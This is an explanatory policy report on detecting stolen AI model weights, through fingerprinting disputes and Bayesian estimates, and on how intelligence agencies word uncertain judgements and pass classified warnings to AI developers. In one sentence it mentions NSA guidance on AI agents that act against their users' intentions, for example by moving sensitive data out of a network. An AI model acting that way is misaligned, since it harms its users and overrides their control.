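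A model can wrongly name OpenAI as its developer even if its weights weren't stolen. The web is full of conversations with ChatGPT and articles about it, and a model trained on them may learn that AI assistants normally give this answer. Distillation can have the same effect. A wrong name may therefore be evidence about a model's training data, but the model has no access to a record of where its weights came from.

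Newer models may misidentify themselves less often. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials. In one of the few errors, OpenAI's o4-mini said it was Claude Instant, an Anthropic model. As errors become rarer, each one might be slightly stronger evidence of theft. However, a thief can easily train a stolen model to give a new name, so the expected name proves little either.

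### Two disputes over released weights

In 2024, students in the United States released Llama3-V, an image-reading model that critics said was a copy of MiniCPM, from the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University. Zhang and Goldstein recount that the critics showed Llama3-V rare ancient Chinese inscriptions and asked for the modern characters. MiniCPM had learned to read these inscriptions, and very few other models could have, so the ability served as an unintended fingerprint. According to press reports at the time, members of the Llama3-V team apologised and withdrew the model.

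A frontier developer could use its own unusual training data in the same way, if that data is still secret. Zhang and Goldstein note that the result depends heavily on which questions are asked, and that outsiders may not know which ones to ask. A model distilled from the developer's model could also pass the test if the distiller happened to ask about the same subject.

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model ended less clearly. In July 2025, Yoon, Chun and colleagues claimed in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had built it from Qwen-2.5 14B, an openly released Alibaba model. They published as the "Honest AGI Community" and named no institution. They alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it had converted a finished model that uses all of its parts for each token into a mixture of experts, which uses only some of them, and then trained it further.

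One test measures how widely the weights in each layer spread around their average, in each of four tables that the attention mechanism uses. This gives four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last, which can be compared with another model's. Pangu's and Qwen's curves had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match. Most pairs among the twelve models tested scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed similar in a known case of upcycling, where Alibaba had turned a small Qwen model into a mixture of experts.

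The test's weakness is that it compares summaries of the weights rather than the weights themselves, so models with similar designs and training methods might produce similar curves. Within the Qwen family, correlations reached about 0.9. Yoon and colleagues gave no false-alarm rate for their threshold, but Zhang and Goldstein later found that the method caught 99.2% of derived models on LeaFBench at a 1% false-alarm rate. This makes the accusation more credible than it looked in 2025.

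Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the claim within days. The lab said it had designed the model for Huawei's Ascend chips and had not built it by further training another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code from other developers and said it had followed the licences. Shared code could explain similar software, but it doesn't explain why the weights follow the same curves. Early checkpoints from Pangu's training would be much better evidence, since a model that Huawei trained from scratch should begin with its own random weights.

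Yoon and colleagues claimed more than their evidence supported. They accused Huawei of fabricating its technical report and suggested that the model's main contributors probably knew of the misconduct. A correlation between weights does not show who knew what. A proven match would not have shown espionage either, because Alibaba had put Qwen's weights online for anyone to download, and the dispute was about credit and honesty.

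### Putting numbers on the invented case

Developer A's case can show how these pieces of evidence combine. All the numbers in it are invented. Before any evidence arrives, the agency's analysts put the chance that the laboratory has stolen A's weights at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. They judge that the source's report is 6 times as probable if the theft occurred as if it didn't, and the resemblance between the models 3 times as probable. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by each factor:

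(1 ÷ 19) × 6 × 3 = 18 ÷ 19

Odds of 18 to 19 equal a probability of 18 in 37, or about 49%, so two fairly weak pieces of evidence have raised the probability of theft from low to nearly one half.

But analysts may multiply the two factors only if the report and the resemblance are independent, apart from their common link to the theft. Suppose the laboratory's engineers had noticed in private tests that their new model behaved like A's published ones, and the source was only repeating their talk. The resemblance would then have caused the report, and counting both would count the same fact twice. Without the factor of 3, the odds are 6 to 19 and the probability is 24%. Even this may be too high, because gossip about a resemblance can't be better evidence than the resemblance itself. A strict analyst would therefore use only the factor of 3, which gives a probability of about 14%.

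The resemblance is also weaker evidence of theft if the laboratory is likely to have distilled A's earlier models. The factor of 3 is the probability of the resemblance after a theft divided by its probability without one. Suppose the laboratory's model has a 60% chance of resembling A's after a theft, 50% if the laboratory distilled one of A's earlier models instead, and 10% if it did neither. If the chance of distillation given no theft is 25%, the chance of a resemblance without theft is 20%, which gives the factor of 3. If the chance of distillation is 75%, the chance of a resemblance without theft rises to 40% and the factor falls to 1.5. If the source's report still has a factor of 6, the probability of theft is then 32% instead of 49%.

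Distillation might also explain the report, because engineers who had distilled A's earlier model might well say they "have" A's model. If that halves the report's factor to 3, the probability drops to 19%.

The result depends just as much on the starting figure, which analysts can't base on past cases because none has been publicly confirmed. With the original factors of 6 and 3, a starting figure of 1% gives about 15%, and one of 20% gives about 82%. Analysts may agree about all the evidence but reach different conclusions only because they disagree about how common such thefts are.

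A can try to improve on the rough factor for resemblance by testing the laboratory's released model. Suppose A can only compare answers and uses Han and colleagues' method. At the published error rates, a positive result is about 40 times as probable for a derived model as for an unrelated one. Combined with the source's report, it would raise the probability of theft from 24% to 93%. But those rates were measured on a benchmark, not on rivals that may have distilled A's earlier models. If such rivals tested positive 20% of the time, another invented figure, a positive result would raise the probability only to about 39%. At the published rates, a negative result would lower it only to about 16%, because the method misses most derived models.

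## Putting an uncertain judgement into words

An analyst who puts the chance of a theft at 24% or 49% must report that estimate, usually in a sentence or two that others will shorten. American and British intelligence agencies have rules for writing such sentences. The rules separate the probability of a claim from the quality of the grounds for it, and readers often confuse the two.

### Likelihood and confidence

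Likelihood is how probable an analyst judges a claim to be. Confidence is how well the sources and reasoning support that judgement, and agencies grade it low, moderate or high. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes confidence as the "soundness and stability of the foundations" of a likelihood judgement. An estimate with unstable foundations could change a lot when new evidence arrives.

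Analysts can judge a claim likely and still have low confidence in that judgement. Suppose an untested source reports a theft, and analysts put the chance that it happened at 60%. If one conversation with the source's colleague could move that figure to 90% or 10%, the analysts should call the theft likely and their confidence low.

Analysts can also have high confidence that a claim is unlikely. Suppose a company has fully investigated 1,000 similar alerts and found a real intruder behind 300 of them. The next such alert is unlikely to be real, and the company can have high confidence in the 30% figure, but that chance is still too high to ignore.

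The distinction caused trouble in spring 2011, when American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and President Obama said he found the discussion confusing. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study decisions under uncertainty, later argued that analysts can always condense such a range into a single figure. In their view, a statement of confidence is most useful when it shows how far that figure might shift with new information. By that reasoning, low confidence is a reason to look for more evidence before taking expensive action, if there is time.

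Some official estimates have given a confidence level but no likelihood. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* quotes a US estimate in which analysts judged "with high confidence" that Iran would not be able to produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. Read literally, the sentence presents a future outcome as certain, although the analysts can hardly have meant that.

### From Kent's essay to official scales

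Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, tried to fix the meaning of probability words. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) begins with an officer describing an aerial photograph. The officer reports a new airfield, says it is "almost certainly" military, and adds that it is "possible" the country will add it to its system of strategic bases. The first statement is close to plain fact, the second gives rough odds, and the third gives no odds because almost anything is possible.

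Kent had learned this from a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "probable", for example, meant a chance of about 75%. There was some evidence that the CIA needed one. A survey reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. Kent lost the argument at the time, and a CIA document (1964) records one objection, that the agency would have to keep changing any such scale to admit new expressions.

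American agencies adopted common rules for expressing uncertainty only after misjudging Iraq's weapons. In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. The version now in force is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later amendments. The table shows its scale of probability terms beside the British one, called the Probability Yardstick.

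| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
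| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The American probability bands share endpoints, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British scale leaves gaps between its bands and has no term for exactly 50%. The two scales differ most just below 50%. A 42% chance of theft is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, so the two governments could seem to disagree about how likely a theft is even when they have given it the same probability.

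ODNI also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two. Analysts must explain where their uncertainty comes from, state any assumption a judgement depends on, and identify signs that would change the judgement.

### How readers understand the words

A fixed scale helps only if readers know it. In an experiment published in 2014 by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, more than 10,000 people in 24 countries read sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has its own scale of probability words, and estimated the probability that each sentence conveyed. Participants who saw only the words, with a conversion table to consult, gave estimates closer to 50% than the panel intended. Estimates were closer to the panel's meaning when the numerical range was printed beside each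 word. If readers of a security warning behave the same way, they will overestimate the probability meant by "very unlikely" and underestimate the probability meant by "very likely".

Both intelligence analysts and laypeople confused probability with confidence in two experiments by Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence analysis for Canada's defence research agency. The experiments had 481 and 624 participants, including 41 analysts. A lower confidence level should widen the range of probabilities that a reader considers reasonable, but it mainly moved readers' best estimates. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the others also gave incoherent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" when other tasks came between the two questions.

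A security chief who reads that theft is "likely" with "low confidence" may conclude that it probably isn't worth worrying about. The analyst meant that the theft probably happened, but that more evidence could easily change the estimate.

### How the Iraq estimate lost its caveats

In October 2002 US agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, and the government published a shorter paper for the public. In the classified text, the agencies acknowledged that they had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile before estimating it at 100 to 500 metric tons. The public paper kept an estimate of a few hundred tons but left out that caveat. Its editors also cut "we judge" from several sentences, which turned judgements into statements of fact. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that removing such caveats had misrepresented the agencies'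 judgements to the public.

But the estimate would still have been wrong with every caveat kept. The classified version expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its weapons programmes, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. It gave confidence levels without explaining their basis, so readers had nothing specific to question. If analysts had stated in the estimate that the judgement about mobile biological laboratories depended heavily on the defector Curveball, readers could have asked who had checked his story.

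### Low confidence and the origin of COVID-19

US agencies attached confidence levels to their judgements about how the COVID-19 pandemic began. In 2021 one agency judged with moderate confidence that the virus had most likely come from a laboratory in Wuhan. Four others and the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the agencies' joint assessments, favoured a natural origin with low confidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence community releases spy agency’s ‘case’ for Wuhan lab leak COVID-19 hypothesis*. The Department of Energy came to favour a laboratory origin in 2023, also with low confidence. That June, ODNI explained that the agencies differed largely because they gave different weight to intelligence reports, scientific publications and the gaps in both. All the agencies still considered both origins plausible.

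In January 2025, the CIA judged that COVID-19 more likely came from a laboratory. A National Intelligence Council memo from that month lists the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy on that side, and four agencies and the council on the other. U.S. Right to Know, a non-profit group, obtained the memo through a lawsuit in June 2026 and describes it in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. News reports in 2025 said the CIA's shift did not come from new intelligence. "More likely" also covers anything above 50%, so the agency's estimate may have changed only slightly. Counting agencies hides the size of the shift, because a move from 49% to 51% changes the count as much as a move from 10% to 90%.

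The memo's release also separated the judgement from its confidence level. In its covering letter, ODNI (2026) listed seven other agencies that had withheld parts of the records. *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article by Hart that favours the laboratory explanation, reports that readers could see the CIA's judgement in June but not the sentence "CIA has low confidence in this judgment". The government released that sentence only in November. The press had already reported the low confidence in 2025, but anyone who relied on the memo alone saw a much firmer claim. ODNI's rule about separate sentences may prevent confusion, but it also makes the confidence level easy to remove.

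Political leaders went further than the agencies. ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) describes research in Wuhan as "now widely viewed as the source of the unintentional lab leak" behind the pandemic. The sentence includes no likelihood or confidence level, and "widely viewed" leaves unclear who holds the view. The same week, Çebi Demir (2026) reported in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* that the agencies had reached no definitive conclusion.

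The full title of the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) likewise promises "the true origins". Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا*, an Arabic article from August 2026, notes that the White House page presents no new scientific study and mostly restates a 2024 congressional report. The remaining redactions were still disputed in late November, when *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) described a retired officer's challenge to them.

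The agencies had identified evidence that would change their minds. According to an October 2023 memo quoted by Hart, proof that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus, or a close relative, would significantly support a laboratory origin. But for the first two gaps on its list of unanswered questions, the council wrote "No specific action planned". Unlike the American agencies, which could not search the Wuhan laboratory's records, a developer that receives a warning can at least search its own.

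### A warning for Developer A

In the invented case, the analysts get 24% or 49% depending only on whether they count the source's report and the resemblance between the models as independent evidence. On the American scale, 24% is "unlikely" and 49% is a "roughly even chance". On the British scale, 49% is a "realistic possibility", and 24% falls just below the band for "unlikely", which starts at about 25%. The phrase could change from one report to the next only because the analysts had changed their minds about whether the source was repeating office gossip, but a reader might assume that the agency had discovered something.

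A warning can prevent that misunderstanding by stating the assumption:

> We judge it unlikely (about 25%) that the laboratory has a copy of your unreleased model's weights. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends mainly on one source, whose reliability we have not established. We assume the source was repeating talk about how closely the laboratory's model resembles yours. If the source learned of a copy in some other way, we would put the chance at roughly even. Records of an unexplained transfer of your model's files would raise the chance much further, and complete records showing no such transfer would lower it.

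The likelihood and the confidence level are in separate sentences, as ODNI requires. The company learns what to search for, and the agency learns what to ask its source. If the agency later revises the likelihood, both can see which assumption failed.

If an agency tells a company only that "a theft of your model weights may have occurred", the statement is true whether the chance is 2% or 90%. The company can't use it to decide whether to spend an afternoon or a month looking, and no later discovery could prove the agency wrong. The UK government warns analysts against using "might" because the word implies a judgement without making clear what it is.

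The short version is easier to release, however, because the longer one reveals that the agency has a source with some knowledge of the laboratory. If the longer version leaked, the laboratory might start looking for the source. An agency that has to hide this can cut the description of the source and still give the likelihood, the low confidence and the records to check. The company would then have to accept the low confidence without knowing the reason for it.

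### Numbers or words

The draft gives both a word and a number, which departs from British practice. The UK government prefers words because a figure such as 55% can look more precise than it is, and because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data. Developer A's case supports this objection, because the 49% looks like a measurement but depends heavily on an invented starting figure.

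The usual reply is that a word on an official scale already stands for a range of numbers, so leaving the numbers out only hides the imprecision. An analyst who thinks the chance is between 15% and 50% can write that range, but no single term on either scale covers it. The draft's "about 25%" would therefore be better with such a range beside it.

Words can also be too coarse for a decision. Suppose Developer A could rebuild its network for $30 million, and the rebuild would prevent a further loss of $100 million if a thief is still inside. The rebuild is worth the money if the chance of a thief is above 30%. The American "unlikely" runs from 20% to 45%, so a company that receives only the word can't tell whether the chance is above 30%. Friedman, Zeckhauser and colleagues found that almost 900,000 forecasts of world events became less accurate when rounded into a few broad bands like those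 of the official scales.

In 2017, Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Zeckhauser tested whether numbers make officials reckless. National security professionals judged risky proposals after reading probabilities in either words or numbers. Those who read numbers were less willing to support the risky action and more open to gathering further information. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, and the effect was strongest among the least accurate. Numbers seem to help the people who read a warning more than the people who write it, so an agency that starts using them should also train its analysts and track the accuracy of their estimates.

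Political misuse is a harder objection to using numbers. An official who wants sanctions can quote "49%" and leave out the low confidence, and an opponent can use the same figure to say the theft probably never happened. Officials can misuse words just as easily, as they did with Iraq and COVID-19. A published number at least lets others check a politician's claim against it, and "about 25%" is hard to pass off as proof that a rival stole the weights. But a number also fits in a headline, which rarely has room for the sentence about confidence.

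## How classified warnings reach an AI developer

The agency can't email its draft warning to Developer A because it is based on a secret report. An official with the right authority must first approve a version that is safer to share, and then someone must find a person at the company who is allowed to receive it.

### From the source to the company

Suppose that Developer A is American and the CIA runs the source. The officer who meets the source writes a report, and the CIA decides how secret it is. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, generally lets an agency that receives such a report share it with other agencies, but the agency that produced it can require them to get permission first. Agencies often do this for reports from human sources. If the CIA has done so, an FBI agent who reads the report needs the CIA's permission to warn Developer A.

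An agent may not know which company to warn. The privacy rules that protect American citizens in foreign intelligence reports also cover American corporations, so a report may identify the company only as "a US company". An official who needs the name has to request it and give a reason.

The usual way to share a secret report with outsiders is a tear line, which a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes as a version that carries the report's substance without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. The name comes from paper reports, where a reader could tear the page along a printed line and pass on the lower half.

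The writer of a tear line has to decide whether the company needs each detail and whether including it would expose the source. The table uses invented details to show how this might work for Developer A.

| Detail in the full report | Use to Developer A | What it could give away | Tear line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source heard about the copy at a meeting on 12 May | Shows that any theft happened before then | Who attended the meeting | "Before the summer" |
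| The laboratory's staff use A's internal codename for the model | Identifies the model and suggests a leak from inside A | Which few people at the laboratory know the codename | "An unreleased model" |
| The files are on a server in a particular building | Almost none | How closely the agency watches the building | Left out |
| The agency has not established the source's reliability | Shows how far to trust the report | That the source is a person | "Low confidence" |

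The codename is the most useful detail and one of the most dangerous to share. If only thirty people at A know it, the laboratory's use of it is good evidence of some kind of leak. The CIA could leave it out of the written version and tell it to one cleared employee in person.

The CIA has a reason to cut more from the tear line than it should, because it loses its source if the tear line reveals too much, while most of the harm from leaving out useful details falls on the company. Officials who know how developers store their models could push back by explaining which details would shorten the search.

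### Who at the company may hear it

Anyone at the company can read an unclassified tear line. To read classified text, a person must meet three conditions under Executive Order 13526. An agency must have found them eligible (this is what a clearance means), they must have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they must have a "need-to-know", which the order defines as needing the information to perform or assist in a lawful government function. A company defending its own network does not clearly meet that definition, although an agency can reasonably argue that the company is helping it investigate.

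Employees can apply for a clearance only if an agency or a cleared employer sponsors them. Investigators then check their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. According to US government figures from early 2025, the average wait for a top-secret clearance was roughly eight months, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Secret clearances took less time, and some applicants get a temporary clearance within weeks. But if Developer A starts the process only when the agency calls, its last useful logs could expire before any of its employees are cleared to read the warning.

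Developer A may already employ people with clearances, such as former officials or staff who work on defence contracts. But they may not understand the storage logs, and each of them must still have a need-to-know for this report.

An AI developer needs a site clearance, separate from its employees' personal clearances, to keep classified documents on its premises. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, grants site clearances, but a government agency or another cleared company must sponsor the applicant, usually because a contract requires access to classified information. The company's top managers need personal clearances too. If the company has no site clearance, a cleared employee can still read a classified warning at a government office but can't take it back to work.

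Officials also examine whether foreigners own, control or influence the company. On the standard form, the company reports, for instance, any foreign holding of 5% or more of any class of its shares. The remedy depends on how much power the foreign investor has. It may be a board resolution that denies the investor access to classified information, or an arrangement in which American citizens run the company and the foreign owner has little say. Gulf state funds have invested in several American AI developers. A small stake without a board seat need not prevent a clearance, but officials have to review it.

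The hardest obstacle is citizenship. Only US citizens can hold an American clearance. Non-citizens with rare skills can occasionally get a limited authorisation up to the secret level, but it doesn't cover intelligence information like the CIA's report. MacroPolo, a research group, found that among the top AI researchers working in the United States in 2022, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Where people studied is only a rough guide to their citizenship, but the figures suggest that many of the engineers best able to interpret a developer's records could not read the report.

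In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, accepts this limit. She expects clearances for private staff to remain slow and the number of cleared people small. She thinks it is neither realistic nor appropriate to spread sensitive information widely through AI companies where non-citizens work. She recommends a core of cleared experts, tear lines for everyone else, and one-time "read-ons" for the most sensitive matters.

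In a one-time briefing, an agency lets someone hear a particular secret without giving them lasting access. In 2013 an FBI official told Reuters that the bureau had given bank security officers one-day clearances after a wave of attacks on their websites. The officers went to more than 40 FBI offices to join a secret video conference about who was behind the attacks. Developer A's security chief could hear about the laboratory this way within days. But if the source reported again a month later, the agency would have to arrange another briefing.

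Executive Order 13526 also lets the head of an agency disclose classified information to people without clearances in an emergency, to respond to an imminent threat to life or defend the homeland. An unconfirmed theft that may have ended months ago would rarely qualify.

### The FBI, CISA and the Commerce Department

The FBI is the most likely messenger. It has offices across the country and doesn't need a contract or an invitation to visit a company. Its guidelines allow it to share information with private parties to prevent a crime or protect national security, and a 2016 presidential directive put it in charge of investigating significant cyber incidents. However, an agent who delivers another agency's tear line may be unable to answer questions because they know nothing beyond its text. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's data on notifications to victims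 of cyber incidents was so incomplete and unreliable that the bureau could not tell whether it was reaching all of them.

The Homeland Security Act lets CISA share threat information with companies and help those that ask. The agency is well placed to send the same technical warning to many companies at once, mostly in unclassified form. It can also sponsor security clearances for people who run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. The government's 2024 list of 16 critical sectors did not include AI development, but it did include information technology, which could cover some developers.

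CISA's role in AI security may be shrinking. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA has no part in it, as Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) probably knows the developers' models better than either. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government testers examine models before release, including in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. But the agreements concern what the models can do, and CAISI does not collect intelligence. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and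 Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that CAISI also lacks a statutory basis to match its mission.

CAISI could be most useful before anyone writes the warning. Its testers may recognise the name of an unreleased model that an intelligence analyst would not, though they can share what they know only if their agreement with the developer allows it.

### What the June 2026 orders require

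President Trump signed two documents in June 2026 that affect how the government works with AI developers. The first, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for software vulnerabilities, checks those it finds and helps distribute patches.

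It opened on 14 July, twelve days late, under the name GOLD EAGLE. Companies join voluntarily and have no duty to report anything, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. In its announcement, the White House promised "actionable threat and remediation information" for government and private defenders, which in context means information about flaws and how to fix them. If a thief had entered Developer A's network through a flaw in a common product, GOLD EAGLE might help other companies fix that flaw, but it was not built to carry a secret report about one company's stolen model. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not said at the launch which agency would run GOLD EAGLE day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

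Another part of the order, more relevant to theft warnings, directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and to share the results with developers "as appropriate". It also sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Both would give agencies a reason to give some of a developer's staff security clearances and set up secure communications, which they could later use to send a warning. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to developers about access to "all the models", but he did not say whether the early-access scheme was fully running, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*.

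The second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026), is more relevant to theft. In it, the president gave four officials 120 days to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The four are the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA, working through its AI security centre. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting staff, and better physical and cyber security for data centres.

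Under the clause, the partnerships "may" include threat intelligence, so the officials could comply without sharing any. The clause lists distillation as a threat but doesn't mention stolen weights, although "secure" plainly covers them. It also omits the FBI and CISA, which usually deliver warnings to companies. Agencies are to coordinate their contacts with companies only "when practicable". The word "willing" means a developer can decline, and a law firm's analysis on Mondaq also describes the effort as voluntary.

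In a separate clause, the president told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign AI that threatens American interests. If agencies watch foreign laboratories more closely, they will probably hear more claims like the one about Developer A and will need a way to pass them on to developers.

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. By early December, no agency appears to have announced a partnership under the clause or described what a partner receives. This is weak evidence that nothing happened, because the memorandum does not require a public report and companies that work with a spy agency often prefer to keep quiet. The closest public product is guidance that the NSA (2026) released with CISA and other bodies on 20 October. It covers AI agents that act against their users' intentions, for example by moving sensitive data out of a network, so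 it concerns a developer's own systems and not foreign thieves. The NSA's press release lists among the partners a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be CAISI under a new name.

### Does the NSA's mandate cover every developer?

The NSA has briefed technology companies on secret threats. The Information reported that top executives from Google, Microsoft and Intel routinely visited NSA headquarters for top-secret intelligence about foreign attackers. The companies and the agencies told each other how hackers had attacked and compromised them. Six people described the meetings anonymously to the reporter. But these were large, established companies, and a young AI developer may lack their contacts and executives with security clearances.

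The NSA's AI security centre is part of its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which mainly serves the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the US military. The Collaboration Center offers defence contractors free services, such as blocking connections to known hostile websites. The NSA's page for the *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the centre's mission as promoting secure AI in national security systems and the defence industrial base. It also lists a broader goal of working with industry to defend "the Nation's SI" (super intelligence, the administration's term for AI). The page cites no legal authority for either.

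NSPM-11 supports the broader reading. It directs the NSA to work with "willing" companies, without requiring them to have defence contracts, and allows technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners". That phrase would make little sense if the companies all belonged to the defence industrial base. However, a presidential memorandum can't override a statute, and the president ordered agencies to carry this one out within existing law and budgets.

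Whether the NSA can help an AI developer that has no defence contract probably depends on the kind of help. The NSA can very likely warn the developer, directly or through the FBI. Monitoring the developer's internet traffic, or giving it the same free services as defence contractors, raises harder questions about money and law. Until the NSA publishes its terms, a developer without a defence contract can't assume that it qualifies for those services.

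The question does not arise for several leading developers because they have contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. But contracts can end, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to end some of them, so they are an unreliable basis for deciding who gets a warning.

### Is the 2015 Act in force?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December. It encourages companies to share technical signs of an attack with each other and the government. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists the Act's protections, including an exemption from antitrust law, confidential treatment of business information, and preservation of lawyer-client privilege. The Act also shields companies from many lawsuits over what they share.

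Congress gave the Act a ten-year term and has since renewed it through short extensions. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that the Act lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, and that Congress then extended it to 30 September and later into December. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a longer renewal over free speech concerns.

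The House's annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 and require the government to maintain its ability to share threat information in real time while protecting secrets. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked Congress to keep that provision in a letter of 1 November. But the Senate had not yet debated its own version of the bill. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that in early December Congress still had no agreement on defence spending, although government funding ran out on the same day as the Act. Congress could pass another short extension or let the Act lapse a third time.

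A lapse would not stop the government from warning Developer A, because agencies don't need the Act to talk to a company. It would matter more when A's lawyers decide whether to hand over logs in reply. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a hacker's server, but even while in force it may not cover everything an agency would want to know about who worked on a model. To be protected from lawsuits when sharing electronically with the government, a company must also generally use the Department of Homeland Security's system. A developer that sends its logs straight to the NSA may not be protected, unless it is following up on an indicator it has already shared.

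GOLD EAGLE is more exposed to a lapse of the Act. In a July letter, industry associations told Congress that the administration regarded the programme as "fundamentally at risk" without the Act.

### Secret indicators inside cleared equipment

An agency can also use classified intelligence to protect a company without revealing it to the company's staff. The agency gives technical indicators, such as the addresses of hostile servers, to an internet provider with cleared employees and secure equipment. The provider compares its customers' traffic with the indicators and blocks anything that matches. Customers don't need clearances because they never see the indicators.

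In 2011, the Pentagon ran a trial with fewer than 20 defence companies. The NSA supplied threat indicators, and providers including AT&T used them to block connections to hostile addresses and quarantine dangerous emails. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University evaluated the trial for the Pentagon. *The Washington Post* reported in January 2012 that, according to their study, the trial detected 52 cases of malicious activity, but only two were detected using NSA data that the companies did not already have.

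Two of the 52 detections were new, or about 4%, which is a poor result for such an elaborate system. But large defence companies already had good security teams and exchanged threat information with the Pentagon, so they may have had less to learn than a young AI developer would. The count also doesn't measure severity, and one of the two new detections might have stopped a serious theft. The Department of Homeland Security later opened a similar service to other critical sectors, but in 2014 its inspector general found that the service was growing slowly.

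This method works against weight theft only if the thief uses a server that an agency has already linked to hackers. It won't catch an employee who walks out with a drive, or a transfer to a newly rented server. It also works mainly on present traffic. In Developer A's case the copying may have ended months ago, so the provider could help only if it had kept records of old connections. The list is also hard to keep secret once the system finds something, because a company that learns which connection the provider blocked can work out what was on it.

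### Three proposals for a better channel

CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner heads, would rely mostly on existing organisations. It suggests in a blog post that CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the agency works with companies, could share more threat intelligence with AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could be the agencies' point of contact for its members. A more ambitious option is an information-sharing centre for the AI industry, like those that banks and power companies have. CSET concedes that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it could reveal sources or methods, but says that agencies could still teach companies how they protect their own secret facilities.

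These changes would be quick and cheap, and they would work well for a warning that applies to every developer, such as a description of a new hacking method. They would help Developer A less, because it needs secret information about itself that it would not want its competitors in the Frontier Model Forum to hear.

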